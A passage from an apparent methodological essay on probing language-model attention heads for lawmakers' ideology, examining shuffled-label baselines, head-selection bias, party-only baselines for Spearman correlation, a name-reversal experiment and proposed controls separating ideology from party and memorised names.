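Cubing the scores keeps the lawmakers in the same order but changes the spacing between them. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.027, while 0.9 becomes 0.729. The Spearman correlation, which ignores spacing, hardly changes. R², the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions account for, depends on spacing, and in Llama 2 it drops from 0.82 to 0.61. This seems to show that the readings follow the original scale and not just a stretched version of it.

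But a probe that detects only each member's party could produce the same drop. For example, a hypothetical legislature could have two parties of equal size, each with a bell-shaped distribution of scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.45 overall and 0.15 within each party, a predictor that used only party would have an R² of 0.89 on the original scores and about 0.52 on the cubed ones.

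The sine transformation replaces a score y with sin(10y), which goes up and down about three times between −1 and 1. Lawmakers with similar politics can get very different labels. For example, a score of −0.30 becomes −0.14, and a score of −0.45 becomes 0.98. The new labels still depend entirely on ideology, but a reading that rises steadily from left to right cannot match this up-and-down pattern. The fall to about 0.55 shows that not every function of a lawmaker's score is equally easy to read from the heads.

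The 0.55 is also not a chance level, because the sine labels happen to have different averages for the two parties. A Democrat at −0.4 gets a label of 0.76, while a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96. In the imaginary legislature, party alone would correlate at roughly 0.4 with the sine labels.

### The best of 1,024 heads

Kim and colleagues describe the 0.15 from shuffled scores as chance performance, but a single head chosen in advance would score close to zero by chance. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the figure is higher because it comes from the best of 1,024 heads.

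When two rankings of n people have nothing to do with each other, their correlation still varies around zero, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1). For 552 lawmakers, this is 0.043. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.25 standard errors above the middle. Multiplying the two gives

3.25 × 0.043 ≈ 0.14

The study's figures for the three models are 0.140, 0.152 and 0.156. The calculation is approximate, and its two main errors have opposite effects. The heads carry overlapping information, so they amount to fewer than 1,024 separate draws, which lowers the expected maximum. The two halves of the lawmakers are not independent tests, because each half is used once for fitting and once for scoring. This makes the standard error larger, which raises the expected maximum.

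Comparing 0.854 with 0.152 is fair because both numbers come from the best of 1,024 heads. It would be unfair to compare the best head on real scores with the average head on shuffled scores.

Subtracting 0.15 from 0.854 to correct for luck would also be wrong, because correlations near 1 vary less from sample to sample. At 0.85, the standard error is only about 0.013. Even if all 1,024 heads were equally good and made independent errors, picking the highest would add only about 0.04, so luck in choosing the head cannot explain the study's main result.

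The same search is much more likely to mislead in a small group. Among the 50 or so senators of one party, the standard error of the correlation is 0.14. A researcher who searched 1,024 heads for the one that best ranks those senators could expect to find a correlation of roughly 0.45 even if no head carried information about their ideology.

### Choosing heads on separate data

Kim and colleagues ranked the heads by their cross-validated correlations across all 552 lawmakers. They then averaged the top heads and scored the average in another round of cross-validation on the same lawmakers. They always tested the weights on lawmakers who were not used to fit them, but they used all the lawmakers, including those in the test half, to choose the heads, the penalty λ and the number of heads to average.

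Nested cross-validation avoids this. A researcher would set aside a fifth of the lawmakers, about 110 people, and use the other 442 to choose the penalty, the heads and how many of them to average, then score the chosen probe once on the 110. Repeating this for each fifth and averaging the five scores tests the method on every lawmaker. A score from only one fifth would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than any gap between the three models.

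The effect of simply reporting the best layer varies a lot between studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers of each of its models for information about spelling. The best layer scored only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than layers chosen for each test set by accuracy on the remaining data.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on recordings of brain waves, found a larger effect. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 comparisons. In nine of them, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's final output only because of this choice. Claims that a property sits in the middle layers are therefore especially vulnerable to this error. The middle-layer pattern in the lawmaker study is fairly safe because it rests on dozens of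 attention heads rather than on the single best one.

A simpler option is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data and then test on separate datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this across 32 layers. It also keeps paired texts on the same side of each split, because a probe trained on one text of a pair may have an unfair advantage on the other.

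### Principal directions

Finding a principal direction takes no labels, so a researcher can compare it with the scores of all 552 lawmakers without holding anyone out. But activations have many principal directions, or components. After the first, each is the line of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. If a researcher correlates twenty of them with DW-NOMINATE and reports the one that matches best, the choice of direction depends on the labels.

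Suppose none of the twenty components is related to ideology and each is tested at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Independence is a reasonable approximation within one layer, because its components are uncorrelated by construction, but components from neighbouring layers overlap. Searching twenty components in each of 32 layers would produce about 32 false hits on average.

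*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such a search on a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had therefore learned nothing about sentiment. The search used 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated the principal components of each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions because they had run many tests without correcting for the number.

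The usual correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 552 lawmakers, a correlation must be at least about 0.08 in either direction to pass a single test. With the correction for 640 tests, it must be at least about 0.17. A component that correlates with DW-NOMINATE at 0.6 passes easily, but one at 0.12 should not count as a finding.

Because a component's sign is arbitrary, a correlation of −0.6 is as good as one of 0.6. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of probes on models that process video, likewise treats baseline AUCs of 0.428 and 0.572 as equally informative.

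A researcher can avoid the correction by naming the component and layer in advance, for instance the first component of layer 16, or by picking the component using half of the lawmakers and reporting its correlation on the other half. Combining several components to get a better match requires fitting weights to the labels, which makes the method an ordinary probe again.

### Control tasks and selectivity

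The standard way of using scrambled labels comes from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes predicted a word's part of speech from ELMo's activations with about 97% accuracy. But if an activation identifies the word, a probe trained on many sentences could learn for itself that "pizza" is a noun. The high accuracy might then reflect what the probe learned more than what ELMo learned.

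Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "pizza" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

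A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method at the time for keeping probes simple, did not reliably help. Results like these are one reason researchers now mostly use linear probes.

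Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe benefits more from memorising their labels there.

Memorising helps in this control task because most of the words in the test sentences also occurred in training. In the lawmaker study, the test half contains only lawmakers who were not in the training half, so memorising cannot help the probe predict their shuffled scores. A single head will score near zero on them unless there is a mistake in the procedure, such as including the same lawmaker in both halves. *Have I Seen Enough?* describes such controls as worth reporting, but only as a check that the procedure was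 set up correctly. The shuffled scores are a good check for mistakes and for luck in choosing heads, but they do not measure how much a probe can memorise.

A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would suit the studies of tweets. One could assign each politician a random party, label all of that politician's tweets with it, and split the tweets at random into training and test sets. If the probe predicted the random parties well on the test set, it would be recognising authors, which could also explain part of its success with the real parties.

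Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, question what selectivity measures. They reason that if only the probe can learn a control task, the probe's accuracy on that task should not depend on which model's activations it is given. They compared GPT-2 with a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. Control accuracy fell from 48.75% with the trained model to 35.76% with the random one for a linear probe, and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with a hidden layer. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, presumably because a trained model's activations make it easier to tell words apart.

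Their own method has GPT-2 itself answer the question after a short trained prefix. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the probe with a hidden layer and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it learned the least by itself when judged by its score on the real task with the random model. It scored 13.1%, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common part of speech, while the other two scored 39% and 48%.

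Despite this objection, selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes trained on the same activations, because the difference in their control scores gives some information about the probes. Comparisons between layers or models are harder to interpret because the activations change too.

### Repeated shuffles and random networks

Belinkov adds in his review that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. He also describes an alternative by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, who score a probe by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This score reflects both the probe's accuracy and its complexity.

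For graded labels such as voting scores, shuffling is the natural choice, and a careful researcher repeats it. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, fitted probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries, shuffled the targets ten times and averaged the resulting errors. They report how much of this error the real probe removes:

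error reduction = 1 − error on real labels / error on shuffled labels

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than with shuffled labels, and 1 means it makes no errors. A probe can score well above 0 and still measure poorly. On coordinates, all the probes scored between 0.35 and 0.67, but they were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, which is accurate enough to get the continent roughly right but not the country.

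More repetitions allow a significance test. One shuffles the labels B times, repeats the whole procedure each time, and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula and notes that it is valid for any number of shuffles B, although B limits how small p can get. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tested ridge probes for a continuous score with 200 shuffles and got p = 0.00498 for all five of its text representations. This is 1/201, the lowest value possible, so it shows that no shuffle did as well as the real labels but doesn't measure how strong the relationship is.

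The scrambled labels have to go through the same full procedure as the real ones. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, had only 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers per activation, so a probe could fit the training data perfectly even if the activations had no relation to the labels. The study used nested cross-validation, with a separate inner round to choose the penalty, and repeated the entire procedure on 200 shuffles of the labels for every layer.

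A researcher who reports only the best layer should also take the best layer from each shuffle. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the best layers averaged about 0.56, and the highest reached 0.622. With real labels, the AUCs were 0.710 to 0.770, which is still higher, but by a smaller margin than the 0.488 average suggests.

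In the lawmaker study, each shuffle would require refitting the 1,024 ridge regressions on activations the researchers already have, so a hundred shuffles would take very little compute. The shuffles would hardly change the conclusion about a correlation of 0.85, but they would matter more for smaller differences, such as those between members of one party.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends keeping the labels but resetting the model's weights to random values, then fitting the same probe to see how well it does. In one experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes fitted to the same layer in 100 randomly reset copies of the model.

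Another experiment repeated a well-known test for place coordinates on a small language model, Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the model's trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers it looks up for each token) and randomised the layers above them. A probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and still reached about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers clearly outperformed the random ones by the end of the network, but much of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings.

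This test would suit the lawmaker study well. The tokens of a name can indicate a person's sex or ethnic background, which are both related to party in the United States. Fitting a probe on a model with trained embeddings and random layers would show how much of the 0.85 a probe can get from these clues. Shuffling the scores cannot show this, because it also breaks the link between the scores and the names.

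### What scrambled labels cannot rule out

Shuffling the scores breaks their link to everything about the lawmakers, including ideology, party, state, age, religion and fame. Suppose a head's activations encoded only how rural a lawmaker's state is. Rural states elect more conservatives, so a probe on that head would predict DW-NOMINATE scores better than chance, and the correlation would disappear when the scores were shuffled. The probe would pass the test without measuring ideology, as would a probe for any other property that correlates with ideology.

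Comparing a probe with shuffled labels can show only that the activations contain something related to the real labels, but researchers sometimes claim more. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* concludes from its shuffled labels that the probe detects whether an answer is correct and not some spurious structure. However, if the model tends to fail on unusual topics, a probe that detected unusual topics would give the same results.

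*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) is more careful. It uses shuffled labels only to check that the labels and the activations are related at all, and adds two controls, a probe on activations compressed to 64 numbers and a classifier that works from the surface of the text without using the model. It also leaves entire types of scenario out of training, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising familiar events.

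*Have I Seen Enough?* also treats baselines that can carry real signal as the informative ones. Its probes predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. This becomes more likely as the video plays, so the paper requires the probes to beat a predictor that uses only the elapsed time. For a political probe, the equivalent would be a predictor that uses only a lawmaker's party, state and age.

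Labels can also be shuffled only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to activations from different points in a model's written reasoning, to separate those that led to a right answer from those that did not. Success was more common at some points than at others, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far the reasoning had got. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same point, which keeps the success rate at each point but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The probes fitted to the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

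With lawmakers, one would shuffle the scores only among members of the same party. A probe that detects only party would do as well on these shuffled scores as on the real ones. If the scores were shuffled among all lawmakers, the same probe would do better on the real scores and could be mistaken for a measure of ideology.

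## Separating ideology from party membership and remembered names

A probe that detects only party can agree closely with DW-NOMINATE because the two parties in Congress no longer overlap on that scale, so a member's party is enough to tell roughly which half of the ranking he or she is in. According to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated to cover 2022), 144 Republicans in the 1971–72 House scored to the left of at least one Democrat, and 52 Democrats scored to the right of at least one Republican. The overlap ended in the House in 2002 and in the Senate in 2004.

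### The score that party alone can reach

The definition of Spearman's ρ determines how much correlation party membership alone can produce. The calculation below does not come from any of the probing studies.

Suppose we rank the n members of a legislature from most to least liberal, once by their votes and once by the probe's readings. Let m of them, a share p = m/n, belong to the more liberal party. If the parties do not overlap in either ranking, the liberal party fills places 1 to m in both, and the other party fills the rest.

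The formula for ρ uses Σd², the sum of the squared differences between each member's two ranks. Since nobody leaves their own party's block of places, this sum splits into one part for each party, D₁ and D₂. Let r₁ be the Spearman correlation among the m members of the first party. Applying the formula to them alone gives

r₁ = 1 − 6D₁ / (m(m² − 1)), so D₁ ≈ (1 − r₁)m³/6

The approximation ignores the 1 next to m², which hardly matters in a party of a few hundred. In the same way, D₂ ≈ (1 − r₂)(n − m)³/6. Putting both into the formula for the whole legislature gives

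ρ = 1 − p³(1 − r₁) − (1 − p)³(1 − r₂)

and because 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ equals 3p(1 − p), this is the same as

ρ = 3p(1 − p) + p³r₁ + (1 − p)³r₂

The first term, the contribution of party membership, is 0.75 when the two parties are the same size. The correlation within each party adds only an eighth of its value. A probe that separates the parties but orders the members of each at random therefore scores 0.75, and one that separates the parties but reverses the order within each would still score 0.50.

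A predictor that gives all members of a party the same reading scores 0.866, compared with 0.75 for one that orders members randomly within each party. It does better because tied members share the average rank of their party, so it never places a moderate at the far end. (The share of the variation in ranks that lies between the parties is 3p(1 − p), and the correlation is the square root of that share.) A probe's readings are almost never tied, so its expected score is 0.75 if they contain no information about the order within parties. A researcher who used a list of party labels instead of the probe would get 0.866.

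The real parties were close to equal in size in the Congress that Kim and colleagues studied. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 116th Congress* (2020) counts 249 Republicans and 285 Democrats, including two independent senators who caucus with the Democrats. With these numbers, the baselines are 0.747 and 0.864. The best single heads scored between 0.846 and 0.861, so party labels alone would have matched the voting scores about as well as any of these heads did.

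The formula also gives an estimate of agreement within parties. If the parties are the same size and have the same internal agreement r, it reduces to ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r. On that assumption, r is about 0.42 for the best head in Llama 2 (ρ = 0.854) and about 0.54 for the best average of 32 heads, which is in Vicuna (ρ = 0.885). These are moderate correlations, and a reader who saw only the overall figures would probably expect much higher ones.

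The estimates depend on the assumption that the parties do not overlap, which is nearly true for the voting scores. Pew checked for overlap within each chamber, whereas Kim and colleagues pooled the chambers. A few members also have no clear party. Justin Amash, for example, left the Republicans in mid-2019, and Pew counted him with neither party.

A researcher has to check whether the probe's readings for Democrats and Republicans overlap. *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) includes the code that Voteview uses to measure overlap in the voting scores. The code counts the Republicans to the left of the most conservative Democrat and the Democrats to the right of the most liberal Republican, then divides by the number of members. A researcher could run the same code on a probe's readings, but a single Democrat wrongly placed at the far right would add nearly every Republican to the count.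 The AUC for telling Republicans from Democrats is less sensitive to such errors.

If the readings do overlap, the true agreement within parties is higher than the simple formula suggests, because party contributes less to ρ and the order within parties must contribute more. For two equal parties with the same spread of ranks and the same internal agreement r,

ρ = 0.75g + 0.5r√(1 − 0.75g²), where g = 2 × AUC − 1

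When the AUC is 1, g is 1 and the earlier result holds. When the AUC is 0.95, a ρ of 0.854 implies an r of 0.57 instead of 0.42.

Both versions recover only an average of the two within-party correlations. An average of 0.42 could mean 0.42 in each party, or 0.84 among Democrats and zero among Republicans. Studies should therefore report the correlation for each party separately. The lawmaker study could do this without running the model again, by sorting its existing held-out predictions by party. With about 250 or more members in each party, a correlation near 0.42 would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is precise enough to be useful.

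### Reading within-party correlations

The ChatGPT scale of senators from Wu and colleagues shows why the separate figures matter. Its correlation with DW-NOMINATE is 0.967 overall, but 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Using a Pearson correlation on the scores themselves also makes a high overall figure easier to reach, because it reflects the size of the gap between the parties. In the imaginary legislature used earlier, where scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 overall and 0.15 within each party, party labels alone would give a Pearson correlation of 0.94.

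The comparison of senators used ChatGPT's answers, not its activations, and the prompts included each senator's party and state. Knowing that two senators are both Democrats does not help ChatGPT rank them, so the 0.838 must come from other things it had learned. But a model may be able to combine many facts into a good answer even if no single attention head contains a good ranking. A probe's within-party correlation could therefore be much lower than these figures, and finding it would require calculating it directly.

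Wu and colleagues also compared their general ideology scale with one for support of gun control. The two correlate at −0.943 across the Senate (the sign is negative because liberals tend to support gun control). The correlation is weaker within each party, at −0.684 for Republicans and −0.570 for Democrats. The two scales place many individual senators differently, even though the overall correlation would suggest that they measure the same thing.

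Political scientists' own measures of ideology can identify candidates' parties accurately but disagree about differences within a party. *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress* (Tausanovitch and Warshaw, 2017) compared six measures, based on questionnaires, votes in state legislatures, Twitter followers, campaign donors, surveys of voters and expert ratings. The measures typically put over 95% of candidates in the right party, but the average correlation between two measures within a party was only 0.57 for Democrats and 0.42 for Republicans.

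Tausanovitch and Warshaw give two possible explanations. The measures may mainly reflect different things, such as what appeals to donors or to Twitter users, rather than a common ideology. Or they may all reflect ideology with a lot of error. Either way, a probe with a within-party correlation of 0.42 to 0.54 would not be unusually bad. In the House between 2001 and 2012, none of the six measures explained more than 60% of the variation in DW-NOMINATE among Democrats (a correlation of about 0.77) or more than about a third among Republicans (about 0.58). The ChatGPT scale did better in both parties, but it rated senators, who are more widely known than House members and probably easier to place.

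The same paper offers a test that avoids correlations altogether. It uses each measure to predict individual votes and compares the errors with those made by predicting from party alone:

improvement over party = (errors from party − errors from the measure) / errors from party

If party alone mispredicts 1,000 votes and a measure mispredicts 920, the improvement is 8%. The Twitter measure achieved 7.8% and the survey measure 8.4% in the one Congress where both were available, just over half of DW-NOMINATE's improvement. A researcher could calculate this improvement from a probe's readings, and a probe that had learned only party would score about zero instead of a misleading 0.75.

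### Reversing the letters of a name

Even a high within-party correlation would not show how the probe achieved it. Because the prompts in the lawmaker study differ only in the name, Kim and colleagues consider whether the models had simply memorised the published scores. They first reply that the same probe gives sensible readings on essays about abortion and immigration, which a table of names and scores could not produce. This is a good argument against a pure lookup table but a weaker one against memory in general, because a model could remember each lawmaker's party and also connect common arguments with the parties that make them.

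Nourji tested how much a name contributes without any political context. The experiment kept the members of the 116th Congress, their real DW-NOMINATE scores and the method of fitting a probe to every head. It replaced the request for a political statement with an instruction to reverse the characters in the person's name and output only the result. The new prompt doesn't mention politics or identify the person as a politician.

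The best heads still predicted the voting scores fairly well. The table compares them with the best heads under the political prompt. The last three columns are calculated, not measured. They use the formula for overlapping parties to estimate the agreement within parties that each score would imply if the probe distinguished Republicans from Democrats with an AUC of 1, 0.95 or 0.90.

| Model and prompt | Best head's ρ | Implied r, AUC 1 | Implied r, AUC 0.95 | Implied r, AUC 0.90 |
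|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, political | 0.854 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2, reversal | 0.771 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1, political | 0.881 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1, reversal | 0.682 | −0.27 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5, political | 0.833 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, reversal | 0.692 | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Two of the reversal scores, 0.682 and 0.692, are below the 0.75 that party alone would give. If the probe separated the parties completely, it could score this low only by ranking the members of each party partly backwards, which is implausible. More likely, the assumption of no overlap is wrong, and the probe places some Democrats among the Republicans and some Republicans among the Democrats. A probe that put only 4.5% of each party on the wrong side and ordered everyone else at random within their party would score 0.68.

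Party could produce most of both 0.771 and 0.854, and the table shows that the same ρ can go with very different rankings inside the parties. The ratio of the two scores therefore cannot be read as showing that names account for 90% of the political signal in Llama 2. The result does show that a probe can get a high score without the model being asked for anything political, so a score of 0.7 or more under the political prompt is no evidence that the model has formed a political perspective for the task.

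### What a name can reveal

The reversal result has at least two possible sources. The model may remember the person, or it may infer something from the name itself.

Even an unfamiliar name carries some political information, because it can suggest a person's sex or race. The Congressional Research Service counted 130 women in the 116th Congress, of whom 107 were Democrats, and 57 African American members, of whom 55 were Democrats. If neither characteristic were related to ideology within a party, a predictor given only a member's sex would correlate with the voting scores at about 0.28. A predictor given only whether a member was African American would reach about 0.26, and one given both would reach about 0.36. Also identifying Hispanic and Asian American members, most of whom were Democrats, would raise the correlation slightly.

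Language models can often infer personal characteristics from names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) asked models to classify American voters as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian from their names. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 82.8% of a Florida sample with equal numbers from each group, where guessing would give 25%. Small models did worse. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got about 61% right in Florida when it was also given the voter's county. A trained readout could still be accurate when a model's own answers are poor. In the same study, further training on about 1,200 labelled names raised the accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 7.3% to 75.7%.

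Still, perfect knowledge of sex and race would give a correlation well below the 0.68 to 0.77 that Nourji found. Most of the reversal result therefore probably comes from information the model memorized about particular people, though the experiment cannot show whether that information is their party, scores or records. Nourji similarly concludes that the probes partly pick up associations with a politician's identity and do not isolate an abstract representation of ideology.

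A probe could plausibly be measuring reputation instead of ideology, judging by how models place European parties. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 compare parties in pairs. The resulting scores matched the judgements of experts and the public more closely than they matched the parties' manifestos. They conclude that GPT-3.5 captures how people perceive a party and not the content of its policies. The same may be true for individual politicians, and a probe that measures reputation would agree with voting scores wherever reputations are accurate.

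### Does the political prompt add anything?

All three models scored higher with the political prompt, by 0.083 in Llama 2, 0.199 in Llama 3.1 and 0.141 in Qwen 2.5. So the political prompt makes voting scores easier to read.

Nourji argues that political framing also changes where in the model the information is. For each prompt, one can rank all the model's heads by how well they predict the scores. Rankings for different Congresses, all using the political prompt, correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, but rankings for political prompts and the reversal prompt correlated at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji takes this as a sign that political framing adds structure beyond recognition of the name.

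That may be right, but the two prompts differ in more than their politics. The political prompt contains the name twice, the second time just before the point where the researchers record the activations. The reversal prompt contains it once, followed by an instruction about the output. This difference would help heads that move information from nearby words on the political prompt, whatever its subject. The tasks also differ, since spelling a name backwards requires attending to its letters. And the prompts for different Congresses are almost identical and cover many of the same people, which would make their head rankings similar even without a shared political subject.

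A closer control would keep the layout of the political prompt and change only the subject. It could ask for a statement by the named person, "a birdwatcher in the United States", and begin the answer in the same way, with the year and the name. If the score stayed near 0.85, the layout would explain most of the gap. If it fell to around 0.7, the word "politician" would matter. Even then, the word might only lead the model to retrieve more stored information about the person, including party. A gain from political framing would therefore not by itself be evidence of a more abstract concept of ideology.

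### Invented politicians with stated positions

A model has no memories of an invented politician that could affect the probe's reading. A researcher can keep the probe exactly as fitted to the real lawmakers, make up a name, and add positions to the prompt, such as support for a carbon tax and opposition to a border wall. If the reading moves left, something in the prompt must have caused it.

Party should vary separately from the positions. Suppose that, averaged over many names, the probe gives these readings:

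| | Liberal positions | Conservative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Called a Democrat | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Called a Republican | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If changing the party moves a probe's reading by 0.8 and changing the positions moves it by 0.2, the probe mostly measures party. If the numbers were reversed, it would be much closer to a measure of ideology. Using every name in all four combinations of party and positions prevents hints in the names from affecting the comparison. One should also run the prompts with no party label, because the original prompts gave none for real lawmakers.

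Invented names with no stated positions are also useful. The model has no information about them to recall, so any systematic differences in the readings measure how much the probe infers from names alone. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* used synthetic names similarly, to check that models were not simply recalling the race recorded in voter files. Accuracy held up on names that appeared in no file. For politics we would hope for the opposite result, since a good measure of a politician's ideology should vary little across names with no history.

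A test can also give real politicians positions that contradict their reputations, for example by having Bernie Sanders argue for a cut in corporate taxes. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) ran a related test of whether simulated members of that parliament kept to their positions when the model received counterfactual debates. A test of a probe would compare its reading for Sanders with its reading for an invented senator making the same argument. The difference shows how much the remembered name changes the reading when the argument stays the same.

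In these tests, the probe can respond to particular words in the stated position, such as "carbon" or "border", rather than to its ideology, so a researcher needs several wordings for each position.

### Obscure and newly elected members

The model has probably memorized more about politicians who have been written about more. A simple test is to group the 552 lawmakers by the length of their Wikipedia articles or the number of news stories about them, then compare the within-party correlations across groups. A much lower correlation among obscure members would suggest that the probe depends on memorized details. The groups should have a similar spread of voting scores, because correlations tend to be higher when the scores vary more.

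A proper test of whether a probe relies on remembered names needs people who entered Congress well after the model's training data ended. Members first elected to their chamber in November 2018, whom the Congressional Research Service counts as 90 in the House and nine in the Senate, arrived too early to test Llama 2. Its training data continued to September 2022 and so included more than three years of their votes, interviews and press coverage. Even people who arrived late enough may have left a long record before entering Congress, since 203 House members in the 116th Congress had previously served in a state or territorial legislature.

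If the probe places newcomers in the right party but cannot rank them within it, the model may lack information about them. This failure would show that the probe's success with established members depends on stored information about them. The model could still have a direction for ideology, since no system can infer a stranger's voting record from a name. A more demanding test would add a newcomer's campaign statements to the prompt, without naming the party, and compare the probe's readings with the votes the person later cast.

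Within a party, a correlation of 0.5 with later voting scores would be a good result for a probe tested on newcomers. Tausanovitch and Warshaw tested their measures on House candidates before their first term, and none explained more than about a third of the variation in later voting scores within a party, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.58. Politicians may change their behaviour once in office, and party leaders and the choice of bills also affect their votes.

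### Members who break with their party

Party membership and ideology predict different positions for politicians who disagree with their party. On abortion, Republican senators Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski describe themselves as pro-choice, while Democrats Joe Manchin and Bob Casey describe themselves as pro-life. On guns, Republican Pat Toomey has supported background checks. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT placed all five sensibly on its scales for these issues, with Collins and Murkowski among the Democrats on abortion and Toomey as the Republican most supportive of gun control.

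A researcher could ask the model to write a statement by each senator on abortion and another on taxes, recording the activations before it starts writing each one. If the probe's readings for the Republicans Collins and Murkowski move towards those of Democrats on abortion but not on taxes, party membership cannot explain the shift. If their readings stay close to those of other Republicans on both topics, the probe may be measuring party membership or general ideology regardless of the issue. Comparing the two topics for the same senator also removes any effect of the name that is the same for both.

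A probe that disagrees with DW-NOMINATE in such cases is not always wrong. ChatGPT's general scale places Manchin to the right of Collins, whereas DW-NOMINATE places every Democrat to the left of every Republican. A probe that put Manchin to the right of Collins would correlate slightly less with DW-NOMINATE, but many observers of the Senate would agree with that ordering.

Some less famous members of Congress have reputations that don't match their votes, which helps to show which of the two a probe measures. Tausanovitch and Warshaw mention the Republican congressman Peter King, whose votes put him among the most liberal members of his party, while survey respondents and his Twitter followers put him in the party's more conservative half. If a probe agrees with the survey, it has probably picked up reputation. One case proves little, but a researcher could list all the members whose votes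 and reputation differ by a set amount and see which of the two the probe matches more often. The researcher should make this list before looking at the probe's readings, so that the readings don't influence which cases are chosen.

### Training on one party and testing on the other

A probe fitted only to Republicans cannot use party to predict their scores, because they all belong to the same party. A researcher can fit the probe to the differences between moderate and hardline Republicans, use it to rank Democrats, and then repeat the test with the parties swapped. Nourji says that analyses controlling for party are among the checks still needed.

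If the probe's direction runs from liberal to conservative, its correlation with DW-NOMINATE among Democrats should be positive. But the probe might instead have learned to score hardliners above moderates. It would then rank Republicans correctly, because their hardliners have the highest DW-NOMINATE scores, but it would rank Democrats backwards and give a negative correlation, because their hardliners have the lowest. Fitting a probe to both parties at once could hide this error, since differences between the parties would account for most of the overall correlation.

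A result near zero is harder to interpret. The model might represent differences among Republicans and differences among Democrats along separate directions, or 249 people might be too few to fit 128 weights well when their scores vary so little. To distinguish these explanations, one can first hold out some Republicans and check that the probe ranks them correctly. If the probe fails this check, the test on Democrats can't show whether the model uses the same direction for both parties.

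The researcher should also choose the head and the penalty using only the training party. Searching all 1,024 heads for the one that best ranks the 285 Democrats could produce a correlation of about 0.19 by chance.

A clear positive result would rule out party labels as the source of the ranking, but the probe could still be relying on other characteristics that go with ideology in both parties. Members from rural districts, for example, may be more conservative than their colleagues in both parties. A probe that had learned to recognise rural politicians from one party would then rank the other party's members in roughly the right order. One can test for this by training a second predictor on the districts' characteristics alone, using the same party for training and the other for testing. The probe's success is evidence that it measures ideology only if it does better than that predictor.

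## Separating ideology from vocabulary and topic

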